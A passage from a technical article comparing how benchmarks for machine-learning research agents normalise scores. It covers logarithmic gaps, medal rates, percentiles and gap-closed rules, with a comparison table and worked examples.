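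Taking logarithms changes scores much more when the upper anchor is nearly perfect. In the dog-breed contest, the log loss is 0.472 at the median, 0.046 at the bronze threshold and 0.0005 at gold. Bronze is therefore 90% of the way from median to gold on the plain scale, but only 34% of the way after taking a logarithm of those values. The logarithmic scale measures the factor by which the error shrinks, which is 10 from median to bronze and 92 from bronze to gold, so the second step is about twice as large as the first. The plain scale is more useful to someone who cares about how many mistakes the classifier makes, and the logarithmic scale to someone studying how hard each further improvement is.

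According to *AI Research Preference Models*, AIRS-Bench makes that second choice for all its tasks. This affects even results far from perfect. In *AIRA_2*, an agent running GPT-5 averaged 0.1968 on a code retrieval task where the best published result is 0.6113. Its reported score is 23.2, but it would be about 32 without the logarithm. The logarithm instead raises scores for results better than the published one. AIRA_2's best code generation score is 159.4, but it would be about 150 without the logarithm. Both estimates assume that the worst agent scored zero, which is consistent with the published figures.

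### Choosing a rule

The rules differ in their anchors, in what they do with failures and in whether the other agents in a study can change a score:

| Rule and example | Lower anchor | Upper anchor | Treatment of failures | Do other agents affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closed (MLRC-Bench, RE-Bench) | Starter baseline | Top human entry or reference solution | Below the baseline is negative unless clipped | No |
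| Percentage improvement (DeltaML-Bench) | Published result | None | Below the published result is zero | No |
| Plain ratio (ResearchGym) | Zero on the metric | Published method | No valid result is zero | No |
| Share of the metric's range (FML-bench) | Established method | None | Below the baseline is zero | No |
| Scale set by human baselines (MLS-Bench) | Worst human baseline | Best human baseline, placed at 0.5 | Invalid is zero | No |
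| Logarithmic gap (AIRS-Bench) | Worst agent | Best published result | The worst agent's score is zero | Yes |
| Medal rate (MLE-bench) | None | Bronze threshold, as a pass mark | Zero, the same as a near miss | No |
| Percentile (*MLE-World*) | Bottom of the leaderboard | Top of the leaderboard | Invalid is zero | No |
| Performance ratio and AUP (MLGym) | None; the baseline is a pass mark | Best agent | Slightly worse than the baseline's ratio | Yes |
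| Position between agents (TML-Bench) | Worst agent | Best agent | Failed runs are left out | Yes |

Of these metrics, gap closed best measures how much of the progress people made on a problem an agent can make from the same starting point. It needs a competent baseline and a wide gap, and reports should give the score for each task as well as the average. Percentage improvement suits someone who has a working method and wants to know how much better an agent can make it. It describes one system at a time, and averaging it over several tasks mostly rewards gains on weak baselines.

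The plain ratio is useful when only the final result matters and the metric has a meaningful zero, as the number of problems solved does. A company choosing between an agent's system and a human one may not care how good the starter code was. But the ratio is a poor guide to how much the agent contributed.

FML-bench's rule measures only how far an agent moved the metric, which is enough for comparing agent programs on identical tasks. MLS-Bench is better for judging whether an agent has gone beyond known methods, since half of its scale is above the best human baseline. *JANUS* (2026), which tests an agent on MLS-Bench, says that metrics with no upper limit go through a sigmoid, a curve that levels off, so one enormous result can't dominate. AIRS-Bench's logarithm suits problems where each further halving of the error is a comparable achievement.

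Medal rates are useful for showing how often an agent's entries would have been competitive, and percentiles are useful for tracking an agent that is improving but still far from a medal. Both are based on where the agent would have placed among the people who originally entered the competition.

Comparing several agents with each other is enough to pick the best one. MLGym's ratios show how much worse the alternatives are, and FML-bench's win rate helps check whether the ranking depends on how the metric is defined. TML-Bench takes the median of each model's first five successful runs, so its score measures the quality of a model's working solutions but not how often the model fails to produce one. Its scores also change when an added model sets a new best or worst result.

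The gap formula has the same problem when the anchors are models. Beam's developers replaced the upper anchor with stronger models as their work progressed, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that combined scores are directly comparable only when the anchors are the same.
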